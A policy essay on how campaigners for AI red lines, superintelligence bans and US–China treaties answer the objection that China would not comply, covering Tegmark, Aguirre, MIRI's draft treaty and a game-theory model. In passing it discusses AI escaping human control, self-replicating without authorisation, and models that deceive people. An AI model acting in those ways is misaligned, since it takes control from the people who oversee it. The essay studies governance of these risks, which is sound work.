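# How campaigners for AI red lines and treaties answer the objection that China would not comply

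## The China objection and the campaigns it is aimed at

Several groups campaign for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Some want governments to forbid a short list of uses, such as giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Their main fear is loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or shut down an AI system.

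The China objection, the most common reply to calls for limits on AI, is that such limits are pointless or dangerous because China would not accept them or would not keep them. American and Chinese developers lead the field, so a limit that binds only one country leaves the other free to carry on. People who take the danger of superintelligence seriously raise this objection, as do people who laugh at the danger.

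### The objection as its holders put it

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the objection at length in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He begins by arguing that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI systems took over AI research and progress sped up sharply.

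China could compete for that prize. Aschenbrenner expected it to build power stations faster than the United States, make good-enough chips at home and steal the key methods from poorly guarded American laboratories. He therefore called a safety treaty "fanciful". In his view, a government that understands AI well enough to fear it also understands the consequences of coming second. He also thought "breakout" would be too easy, because either side could drop the limits and race to superintelligence before the other had time to respond.

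He supports this with a comparison to nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had gone down to zero, the first to rebuild a few would have had a decisive advantage over the other. Aschenbrenner thinks a halt to AI would resemble the zero-warhead case.

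He opposes a deal with China while the two sides are nearly level, but he would support one later. He wants the democracies to gain a lead of perhaps two years and spend part of it on safety work. Once it is clear that America will win, they would offer Beijing noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for nonproliferation and safety rules. He argues far more from incentives than from anything known about Chinese policy, and he writes that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. His argument that an earlier deal would be unstable also assumes that a few months' lead would be decisive, which nobody has been able to test.

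President Donald Trump puts the objection more briefly. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that asked developers to slow down together and governments to negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. The next day, reporters asked Trump whether the industry needed stricter rules or a slower pace. He replied that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) quotes him most fully. He held to this position on 19 November, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

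Aschenbrenner fears superintelligence as well as China, but Trump calls the fears about AI "a hoax", as The Straits Times reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Campaigners who argue from shared danger can persuade only people who believe the danger is real.

People who doubt a treaty may still support talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour US–Chinese meetings on shared technical risks such as cyber attacks. They want those meetings limited to exchanging best practice, with no attempt at an arms-control-style deal.

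### Five claims inside the objection

The objection bundles five claims, and an answer to one of them may do nothing for the rest.

1. China would not sign.
2. China would sign and cheat.
3. The cheating would not be caught.
4. China favours limits only because it is behind.
5. Restraint at home meanwhile gives China the lead.

Whether China would sign depends on what its leaders think they would gain. Aschenbrenner infers that they would refuse because there is so much to gain from advanced AI, so a reply has to show that Beijing has its own reasons to want a limit. China's record with other treaties is some evidence of whether it would cheat after signing, but even a government that usually keeps its word might break it for a permanent military advantage.

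Detection is a separate and largely technical matter. Aschenbrenner supposes, without arguing the point, that a treaty-breaker could run a crash programme in secret. In a footnote, he reckons that the recipe behind a better training method "could be conveyed in a one-hour call". Inspectors cannot count ideas as they can machines, which is why proposals for verification (checking that another party is keeping an agreement) tend to begin with hardware. Inspectors also have to be quick, because finding a secret programme after a year is no use if a few months' head start is decisive.

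Trump shares the suspicion about Chinese motives. Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* reports him saying that the campaign against AI satisfies only Chinese interests. This suspicion is hard to reconcile with the claim that China would refuse to sign, because a country that is losing a race has good reason to sign an agreement that stops it. Aschenbrenner's own plan relies on that motive. A critic can hold both views by adding that China would accept only a limit that slowed America and not itself, or that it would sign and carry on in secret, which repeats the charge of cheating. A version of the worry that is harder to answer is that if China supports a limit because it is behind, it will lose that motive once it catches up.

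The fear of handing China the lead doesn't depend on China acting in bad faith, because a country could fall behind simply by restraining itself before others do. Some campaigners share this fear. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a statement for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour oppose an American ban on new data centres as "unilateral disarmament", though they want each country to ban superintelligence without waiting for the others.

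All five claims concern what China would do, with American willingness assumed. Trump gave reason to doubt that willingness on 26 September, when he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026, an Al Jazeera report reposted by ChinaTechNews). Even if campaigners settled every doubt about China, they would still face this one about the United States.

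### Red lines, bans and slowdowns

A red line is a specific use or behaviour of AI that states forbid under all circumstances. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. Red lines on use restrict people, for example by forbidding governments to delegate a nuclear launch to an AI system or companies to pass off a chatbot as a human. Red lines on behaviour restrict what the system can do, such as replicating or significantly improving itself without human authorisation. The call's organisers offer these as illustrations and endorse no particular list.

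Campaigners call red lines "the lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. This is clearest for rules on use, which let a state keep the technology and give up one application. But compliance is hard to check from outside when the state keeps the technology, because the forbidden use may run on the same machines as the permitted ones.

A ban on superintelligence forbids a kind of system, regardless of how its owner intends to use it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, called in October 2025 for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports it. States would give up far more under such a ban than under a red line on chatbots, because the United States and China would both be forgoing what Aschenbrenner expects to be a more powerful weapon than any before it.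 No agreed test identifies the last safe step before superintelligence, so treaty drafters have to limit things they can measure now. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that caps the size of training runs, restricts some research and puts large groups of chips under inspection, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

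A negotiated slowdown still aims to reach superintelligence, but more slowly. The main example is "Plan A", a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Companies in several countries would keep building larger systems, but slowly and in view of one another. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says he wants them to disclose "everything but the model weights". The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. He thinks the economy could still double in size every year under the slowdown, a claim he defends in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

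Others ask only for the option of slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has since assessed the proposal and partly endorsed it.

The campaigns differ in how much they need from China at the start.

| Campaign | Who runs it | What it wants limited | Must China join first? |
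|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | A US non-profit; its president is Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT | Development of superintelligence | No. Tegmark argues that a ban would serve Beijing's own interests |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society | Specific uses and behaviours, which states would still have to choose | No. A group of willing states could open negotiations |
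| ControlAI | A campaigning non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded | Superintelligence, and the chips, data centres, methods and existing systems that could lead to it | Not for a ban on superintelligence. Limits on the rest begin only once enough countries have joined |
| MIRI | A research non-profit; its Technical Governance Team wrote the draft treaty | Large training runs, large groups of chips and some research | Yes. China and the United States are the founding parties |
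| AI Futures Project | A forecasting group under Daniel Kokotajlo | The pace of progress towards superintelligence | Yes. The plan is a US–Chinese deal |

### Compute, FLOP and chips

A limit on what developers may build needs something to measure, and compute is the usual choice. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication, and the total number of them gives the size of a training run. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

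training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI would forbid any training above 10²⁴ FLOP. By 2025, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, which required more than ten times MIRI's proposed limit.

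FLOP measures the computation used to train a model, not the model's ability. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the company's early language model GPT-2 may have cost around $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs about $73. Part of that fall is due to cheaper computing, and much of the rest to better methods. As methods improve, a fixed FLOP ceiling allows more capable systems each year unless somebody keeps lowering it.

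Chips matter because computation on this scale requires so many of them. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. At that speed, one chip would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so developers link thousands of chips in data centres, which take up land and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could start tracking chips at the few companies in the supply chain. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines this requires.

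None of those three firms is Chinese, which gives Washington leverage. Defending his government's restrictions on 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said NVIDIA's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and he thought the Chinese "probably many years behind" in making their own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Aschenbrenner had been less sure in 2024. He estimated that Chinese chips cost two to three times as much for the same performance, but thought China could accept that because electricity would become the tighter constraint. Over the previous decade, China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total.

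The dispute over Chinese chips matters for measuring China's computing power as well as for the AI race. As long as China depends on foreign suppliers, outsiders can estimate much of its computing power from those suppliers' sales. Once China makes advanced chips in large numbers, outsiders will need access to its factories to get a reliable count, and Beijing would have to consent to that.

### The US government's term "super intelligence"

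On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI"; the text of the order appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* shows that the new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans. This would include a program that recommends films. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* immediately warned of confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" for something that, in its judgment, no present system comes near.

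A few days before the order, the White House said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By November The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) was describing a new US–Chinese dialogue on "superintelligence", spelled as one word. The dialogue was meant for sharing testing methods and setting up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. A reader could easily mistake it for negotiations on the ban that FLI and ControlAI want. When Bessent spoke later that month of "military decisions that SI makes", he likewise meant AI in general. Campaigners who write "superintelligence", or ASI for artificial superintelligence, mean only a system that would outperform all humans.

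## The Future of Life Institute: why a ban would serve Beijing

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) disputes the objection's first claim, that China would not sign. Its president, Max Tegmark, argues that a government determined to stay in power has its own reason to forbid superintelligence at home, whatever its rivals do. If he is right, Beijing would already want a limit, and American diplomats would only have to help each side trust that the other was keeping to it.

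### Tegmark's argument

In *The Hopium Wars*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Tegmark (2024) attacked a strategy that Dario Amodei calls the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. It would then offer them a share of the benefits if they gave up competing. Aschenbrenner's plan is similar. Tegmark replied that if the West raced to build powerful AI, China would almost certainly do the same, and both sides would skimp on safety to win.

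He writes mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, but he expects AGI to lead to superintelligence quickly. He wrote in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) that a system better than people at general thinking would also be better at AI research, and could therefore improve itself.

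His argument starts from the claim that developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. It assumes that AGI will come before a reliable method of control, but not that it will come by a particular date. His research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, and he thinks it highly unlikely that such a method will arrive in time if companies keep scaling up. He says most of what companies call alignment trains language models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He challenged readers to produce a plan for controlling AGI.

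Some readers did offer outlines. Tegmark replied to one by pointing out that it contained no proof and no numerical limit on the risk of the kind regulators require for aircraft and nuclear reactors. The lack of these is a fair reason not to build the system yet, but it does not establish that the builder would lose control. One commenter argued that only a few of the many possible methods have to work. Tegmark's first step is an informed judgement about where the research is heading, and people who know the field disagree with it.

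If Tegmark is right about control, countries competing to build AGI are in what he calls a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one builds it. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser.

Tegmark thinks the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in control, so it would gain nothing by letting a Chinese company build a system that took control away from it. He told CNBC, in an interview that Newsio's *China’s AI balancing act* (2024) reproduces, that Beijing would have reason to prevent this even if the United States did not exist. *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, a South China Morning Post column, made a similar case before his essay, when most experts still thought superintelligence was decades away. It pointed out that Chinese censors routinely ban supernatural stories for suggesting that there are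 powerful forces nobody can control.

Tegmark wants both countries to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. To protect its own citizens, each government would set safety standards for it, as governments already do for drugs and aircraft. AGI would fail those standards until a developer could show that it was controllable. Once both countries had such rules, they would share an interest in imposing them on everyone else, and he gave CNBC the example of North Korea.

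Several commenters thought the definition of tool AI assumed what Tegmark had to prove. One accepted that people can control AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because it works in a narrow domain. Nobody knows how much risk comes with a general assistant that manages a person's daily affairs, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build one. This matters for China's incentives because Tegmark can promise Beijing nearly all the benefits of AI only if a clear line separates the safe systems from the dangerous ones.

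His argument is a better answer than most to the suspicion that China favours limits only because it is behind. If anything, a country's fear of losing control should grow as it catches up, because the leading country would reach the dangerous systems first.

### Musk's warning to Chinese officials

To show that this reasoning can move Chinese leaders, Tegmark told CNBC a story he had heard from Elon Musk. In the story, Musk told Chinese officials at a "high level meeting" in early 2023 that if anyone built AGI, the superintelligence would control China, not the Communist Party. Tegmark said that Musk got a very strong reaction, that some of the officials had never thought about this, and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. CNBC asked the Chinese foreign ministry and Tesla about the story, but its article includes no confirmation from either.

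Musk told part of the story himself in July 2023, in an online discussion with two members of Congress, Mike Gallagher and Ro Khanna. According to the South China Morning Post, he had spent three days in China at the end of May, and he said he had warned senior leaders there that a digital superintelligence could usurp the Party's power. TechSpot quotes him as saying the warning "resonated because no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence". His account is first-hand testimony that he gave the warning, but it offers only his impression of how the officials reacted, and officials receiving a major foreign investor have reasons to look impressed.

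He also admitted to having "some vested interests in China", as Edgerton reported for Bloomberg. Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai. Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was unconvinced and asked whether China had ever played a constructive role in existing global institutions.

The dates do not fit Tegmark's version either, at least if he meant the visit in May. China's internet regulator published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, before Musk arrived, and the final version in mid-July, about six weeks after he left. They were also not China's first AI rules, since it had already regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2023 rules mostly cover what public chatbots may produce. They show that the government wants to control AI's output, which supports Tegmark's view of the Party's priorities but is little evidence of whether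 the Party fears superintelligence.

In July 2026, however, Musk told The Economist that there was a "good chance" China would lead the world in AI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk* (2026) summarises him as saying that only a shortage of computing power stood in the way. He did not say that caution prompted by his warning three years earlier was also holding China back.

### Aguirre on how a race could end

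In March 2025, Anthony Aguirre, FLI's co-founder and executive director, made a longer case in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre (2025) starts from the same point as Tegmark, writing that if humanity loses control to AI, the Chinese Communist Party will lose control of China and every other government will lose control of its own country.

He also sees only four ways a race could end. The racers may stop, by agreement or because somebody forces them to. One may win and stop the rest. They may destroy one another's capacity to continue. Or several may reach superintelligence at about the same time.

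Winning is hard because the winner has to stop everyone else from building the same thing. Its rivals, some of them nuclear-armed, would expect this and have strong reasons to steal or destroy the technology, perhaps starting by sabotaging training runs and attacking chip factories. If several countries build it at about the same time, Aguirre expects that either the AI systems will end up in charge or hostile states will face one another with far more powerful weapons.

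This gives Beijing a reason for restraint that holds even if the machines can be controlled. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, had already used the argument against Aschenbrenner in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024). If superintelligence does confer a decisive military advantage, he argued, China and Russia would probably attack before the United States could get it. By the same reasoning, a Chinese government that was about to win the race should worry about being attacked. But the argument could also push Beijing away from restraint, since a country that expects its rival to win may prefer to race or to strike.

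Aguirre concedes, as Tegmark does not, that no participant can stop alone while they all believe the race can be won. They can escape only by coming to see it as a suicide race, and he thinks this happened near the end of the Cold War. Scientists had warned of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would chill the climate, so that even an unanswered attack would be disastrous for the attacker. Large arms reductions followed, though Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the state of the Soviet economy also contributed, among other causes, and both sides kept thousands of warheads. The comparison suggests that shared fear can bring rivals to an agreement, but it gives less reason to expect them to give up a weapon entirely.

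In Aguirre's plan, China and the United States must first "independently decide" not to build superintelligence, and then sign an agreement with strong verification to assure each other that nobody is cheating. He puts the national decisions first because he thinks the record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great". The record is better when they do not want it. He notes that armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers are probably possible, but militaries have chosen not to create them. That example is encouraging, but it is an easier case than superintelligence because militaries do not expect a rival's clones to decide the next war.

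He still thinks an international agreement is essential, because developers could get round a ban in one country by moving to another. He proposes that each country hosting AI systems cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, with a separate limit on how fast a system may run. When he wrote, no developer had used that much computation to train a system. His cap is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty, so Beijing would give up much less at the start, though it would probably have to give up more later as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, work that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in under eight years.

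What Washington does also affects China's decision. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. Aguirre thinks this would hardly speed up American companies, which already have nearly all the money and staff they can use. He expects it to prompt a similar project in China and make an agreement much harder to reach.

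### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI's best-known demand, the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, doesn't include this reasoning about China. It is a single sentence calling for a prohibition, and its only conditions for lifting the prohibition are scientific consensus and public support. The full text appears in FLI's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), whose web page is now dated 27 March 2026.

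The sentence doesn't mention any country. It leaves open whether one government should act alone or many together, who would enforce the prohibition, and what should happen if China refused. This vagueness probably helped FLI collect signatures. The signatories include Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three are unlikely to be relaxed about Chinese power. Their signatures show that they accept a prohibition in principle, but not whether they would accept one that bound only Americans. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

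FLI published a poll alongside the statement, in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll covered only Americans, and the condition about public support is also hard to apply to China, where people cannot vote the government out or campaign freely against its policy. A treaty would need to specify whose public has to agree and how to determine whether it does.

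### The argument as a two-player game

Tegmark writes that American and Chinese leaders "still haven't fully understood the game theory payout matrix", but he does not give the matrix. Filling one in with invented values makes it easier to see what must be true for his argument to hold.

Suppose that China and the United States each choose either to race or to refrain. If both refrain, each scores 0. If one races alone and keeps control of what it builds, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race and both keep control, they end up level and score 0 each. If anyone loses control, the result is a catastrophe that costs both of them 100. Call the probability of this catastrophe p, and for now assume it is the same whether one country races or two. China's average score is then:

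| | America refrains | America races |
|---|---|---|
| **China refrains** | 0 | −10 − 90p |
| **China races** | 10 − 110p | −100p |

If America refrains and China races, China gains 10 with probability 1 − p and loses 100 with probability p, for an expected payoff of 10 − 110p. If China also refrains, it scores 0. Racing is therefore better for China only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%.

But if America races, China does better by racing too. If China refrains, it loses 10 when the Americans succeed and 100 when they fail, for an average of −10 − 90p. If it races, its average is −100p, which is better by 10(1 − p), a positive amount unless failure is certain. China cannot avoid the danger by holding back, because the Americans are creating it anyway, so it may as well try to avoid defeat.

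When both governments put p below 9%, each races whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced. Above 9%, each does best to match the other, whether the other races or refrains. Shared fear therefore makes mutual restraint stable, since neither side gains by breaking it, but both may still end up racing. At a risk of 20%, two countries that refrain score 0 each, and two that race score −20 each. A country that refrains while the other races scores −28, the worst result.

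China then does better to refrain if it thinks the probability that America will refrain is greater than (1 − p)/10p. The more dangerous each side thinks the technology is, the less confident it needs to be that the other will refrain. At a catastrophe risk of 10%, China would have to be 90% confident that America would refrain. At 20% it would need to be 40% confident, and at 50% only 10%.

The same 9% threshold applies to cheating. A country that signs a ban and secretly breaks it is racing alone, and above the threshold it expects to lose by doing so. A fear strong enough to make China sign would therefore also remove much of the temptation to cheat. But Washington cannot inspect what Chinese leaders believe, so even a ban signed in good faith would need some form of verification.

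Tegmark and Aguirre both expect a race to make catastrophe more likely, because rivals in a hurry neglect safety. Suppose the risk is still 20% when one country races but higher when both do. If America is racing, China still scores −28 by refraining, but now loses 100 times the joint risk by racing. Once the joint risk exceeds 28%, China should refrain whatever America does, and the same goes for America. Tegmark describes this situation when he says that each government would stop without waiting for the other. It requires the second racer to add more than eight percentage points to the risk, so AGI being dangerous is not enough.

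### What Beijing might believe instead

The thresholds concern what Chinese leaders believe, whether or not they are right. They may think the risk is low. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, the leadership showed new confidence about AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and encouraged local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure more quickly. Leaders could still fear superintelligence while promoting today's systems. A year earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had found "mounting evidence" that China shared concerns about extreme risks, and MIRI has since collected statements by Chinese officials and scientists.

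Both sides may race even if only one of them thinks the risk is low. If Beijing puts the risk at 5%, it expects to gain 4.5 by racing alone and will race whatever America does. A US government that puts the risk at 20% should then race too, unless it thinks a second racer would push the risk above 28%.

Chinese leaders may also accept that AGI is dangerous in general but believe they can control their own. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou, reports that China's top state-funded AI institutes are trying to reach AGI by giving AI systems the Party's values and then placing them in real environments to learn. A researcher who thinks values can be installed this way has less reason to fear the resulting AGI.

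In CNBC's article, as reposted by Newsio, the bluntest reply to Tegmark comes from Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China. "I would not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities" out of fear for Party rule, she said. People had made similar predictions about the internet, she added, and all of them were wrong. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while using regulation to restrict what AGI may do inside the country. Tegmark could answer that the internet never had goals of its own, and that a censor who can block a website may be helpless against a superintelligence. Even if he is right, the Party may well expect to control AGI, as Schaefer suggests, because it has already controlled the internet, which was also supposed to be uncontrollable.

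Even officials who fear AGI might want to build it. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* suggested that a government that believed it could contain an AGI in a laboratory would want one to study, to learn what its enemies might soon have. The more dangerous Tegmark made AGI sound, the more that government would spend to get it first, unless he also convinced it that the AGI would escape.

Fear of an American victory could also make China less willing to refrain alone. The game above scores losing the race at −10, a tenth as bad as catastrophe. Aschenbrenner describes a victory so complete that the loser could never recover, and a Chinese leader who took him seriously might score losing at −50. If America racing alone carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, China would then score −60 by refraining. The joint risk would have to exceed 60%, instead of 28%, before refraining alone made sense. If Chinese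 leaders thought defeat as bad as catastrophe, refraining alone would not make sense at any level of joint risk.

Many Americans have the same fear in reverse. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that people such as Amodei think permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely than extinction. Tegmark replied that it would still be crazy for them, or for China, to build something they had no convincing plan to control. He said both countries could go on developing tools they did control, and nuclear deterrence would keep either from trying to conquer the other. This describes a world in which neither country builds such a system, and leaves open what a government should do if it believes its rival will build one.

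Events have so far gone against the American half of the argument. In November 2024 Tegmark told Euronews that Musk's influence on Trump could lead to more AI safety standards (Davies, 2024). Two years later Trump opposes any slowdown. An American president has as much to lose from an uncontrollable machine as the Communist Party does, so if that were enough to produce a ban, Washington should have been moving towards one.

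Tegmark says leaders have yet to grasp their own interest because a well-funded disinformation campaign has persuaded them that companies will learn to control AGI in time. He compares it to the campaigns for tobacco and leaded petrol. He may be right about the lobbying, but this explanation makes his claim hard to test, because he can count any government that bans AGI as confirmation and say that any government that builds it was misled.

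### What would change Tegmark's mind

Akash, a LessWrong user sympathetic to the essay, asked Tegmark what evidence would make him give up on cooperation with China, and what he would recommend then. If there were compelling evidence, much stronger than any now available, that China's leaders wanted AGI as fast as possible and would not work with the United States, Akash could see only two options. The United States could try to build AGI first, which is the entente strategy, or it could hope that China would change course as it came closer. Akash did not think the world was in that position, and he warned that many people have an incentive to claim it is.

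Tegmark replied without answering either question. He rejected the assumption that China or America would abstain only because of an agreement between them. He wrote that each would abstain unilaterally, because neither government has an interest in letting one of its own companies take away its power.

Another commenter argued that this does not settle the matter, because some leaders think it is in their country's interest to risk losing control if the alternative is that the other side takes over. Either country could also set strict safety standards for consumer products while its military secretly pursued AGI. The commenter thought Tegmark's argument would work if each side could trust the other to apply its rules everywhere, but that requires international cooperation and not just self-interest. It would also work if everyone knew that AGI was very likely to be uncontrollable, but that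 was already in dispute.

Brakel states the condition more directly, writing that pursuing cooperation is "foolish if China will race ahead regardless". In September 2024 he named two influential Chinese figures who were pushing against restraint: Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, and Yin Hejun, the science and technology minister. But he judged that more cautious voices seemed to be winning "for now".

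## MIRI's collection of Chinese statements: what it shows and what it leaves out

Tegmark's case depends on what Chinese leaders believe, which outsiders have to judge mainly from what Chinese officials and scientists say in public. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo published in April and revised in July, consists almost entirely of footnoted quotations from such statements. MIRI offers them as evidence of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI".

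The collection shows that people in China do discuss the risks of AI, contrary to a common belief. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, said he suspected that China had "no parallel conversation" about these risks. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, cites his remark as an example of what people assume when they cannot read Chinese. The objection that China would not comply is harder to answer, because a government that worries about AI may still refuse to sign an agreement, or sign one without intending to comply.

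### The entries by weight

The July edition has twelve entries. Five quote leaders or diplomats, two concern official documents, one concerns an institute and four concern individual scholars.

Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 carries the most authority. He called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Party writers have since repeated this wording, so loss of control is now a respectable subject for Chinese officials.

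It is less clear what the people quoted mean by "loss of control." CISS's *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary of AI risk terms from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It can mean that people have lost the ability to manage a system, or just that the system isn't working as its rules or users require, which would include a chatbot that insults the Party.

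MIRI's extract also leaves out Xi's next sentence, which Chen Zhimin (2026) quotes in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* ("Three paths for China's leadership in global AI governance"), an article in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. In that sentence, Xi urged countries to oppose overstretching national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Party writers make the same complaint about export controls on AI technology. Beijing may therefore want any bargain to include relief from chip restrictions, which Washington regards as leverage.

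The other leaders mostly called for talks. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Premier Li Qiang called in July 2025 for a global framework "as soon as possible". At the UN Security Council in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun wanted humanity to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". None of them named a system China would not build. Only Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons specifies something both governments would give up.

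The official documents are just as general. In October 2023 the Chinese foreign ministry supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI, and in July 2025 it renewed its call for a shared safety framework. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, agreeing with the United States and others that international cooperation is the best way to address many AI risks. Official documents are often better evidence of intentions than speeches, because ministries have to act on them, but these set no limits for a ministry to enforce, and MIRI lists no Chinese laws.

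MIRI opens by claiming that China has signalled willingness to engage "since at least 2017", citing the State Council's AI plan of that year. It does not mention the plan's goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, for which the plan is better known in America. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, traces American fears of losing an AI race back to the plan.

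The institute is the China AI Safety & Development Association, which was founded in 2025 and calls AI governance "vital to the future of humanity". Its leaders include the well-known scholars Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. A body like this can advise officials and work with foreign researchers, but nothing in MIRI's entry suggests that it could stop a company from training a model.

The individual scholars use the strongest language. Yao, a Turing Award winner, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng told the Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction, and signed FLI's open letter that year calling for a pause in training the largest models. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, argued in April 2025 that the United States and China should rebuild trust to address existential risks. Zeng appears in four of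 the twelve entries, so the collection has fewer independent voices than entries.

Logogram suggests that the scientists mean what they say, because they say most of it in Chinese to Chinese audiences, which would make little sense if they were trying to deceive foreigners. The Party limits what they can say, but they have considerable freedom on questions that its leaders have not settled. Some may also speak up because they want to join an international class of far-sighted experts. But most of MIRI's entries come from Davos, the UN, a meeting with Biden and other occasions with foreigners present. Those speakers may well be sincere, but a government that only wanted to look responsible would have said much the same.

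### Changes between the editions

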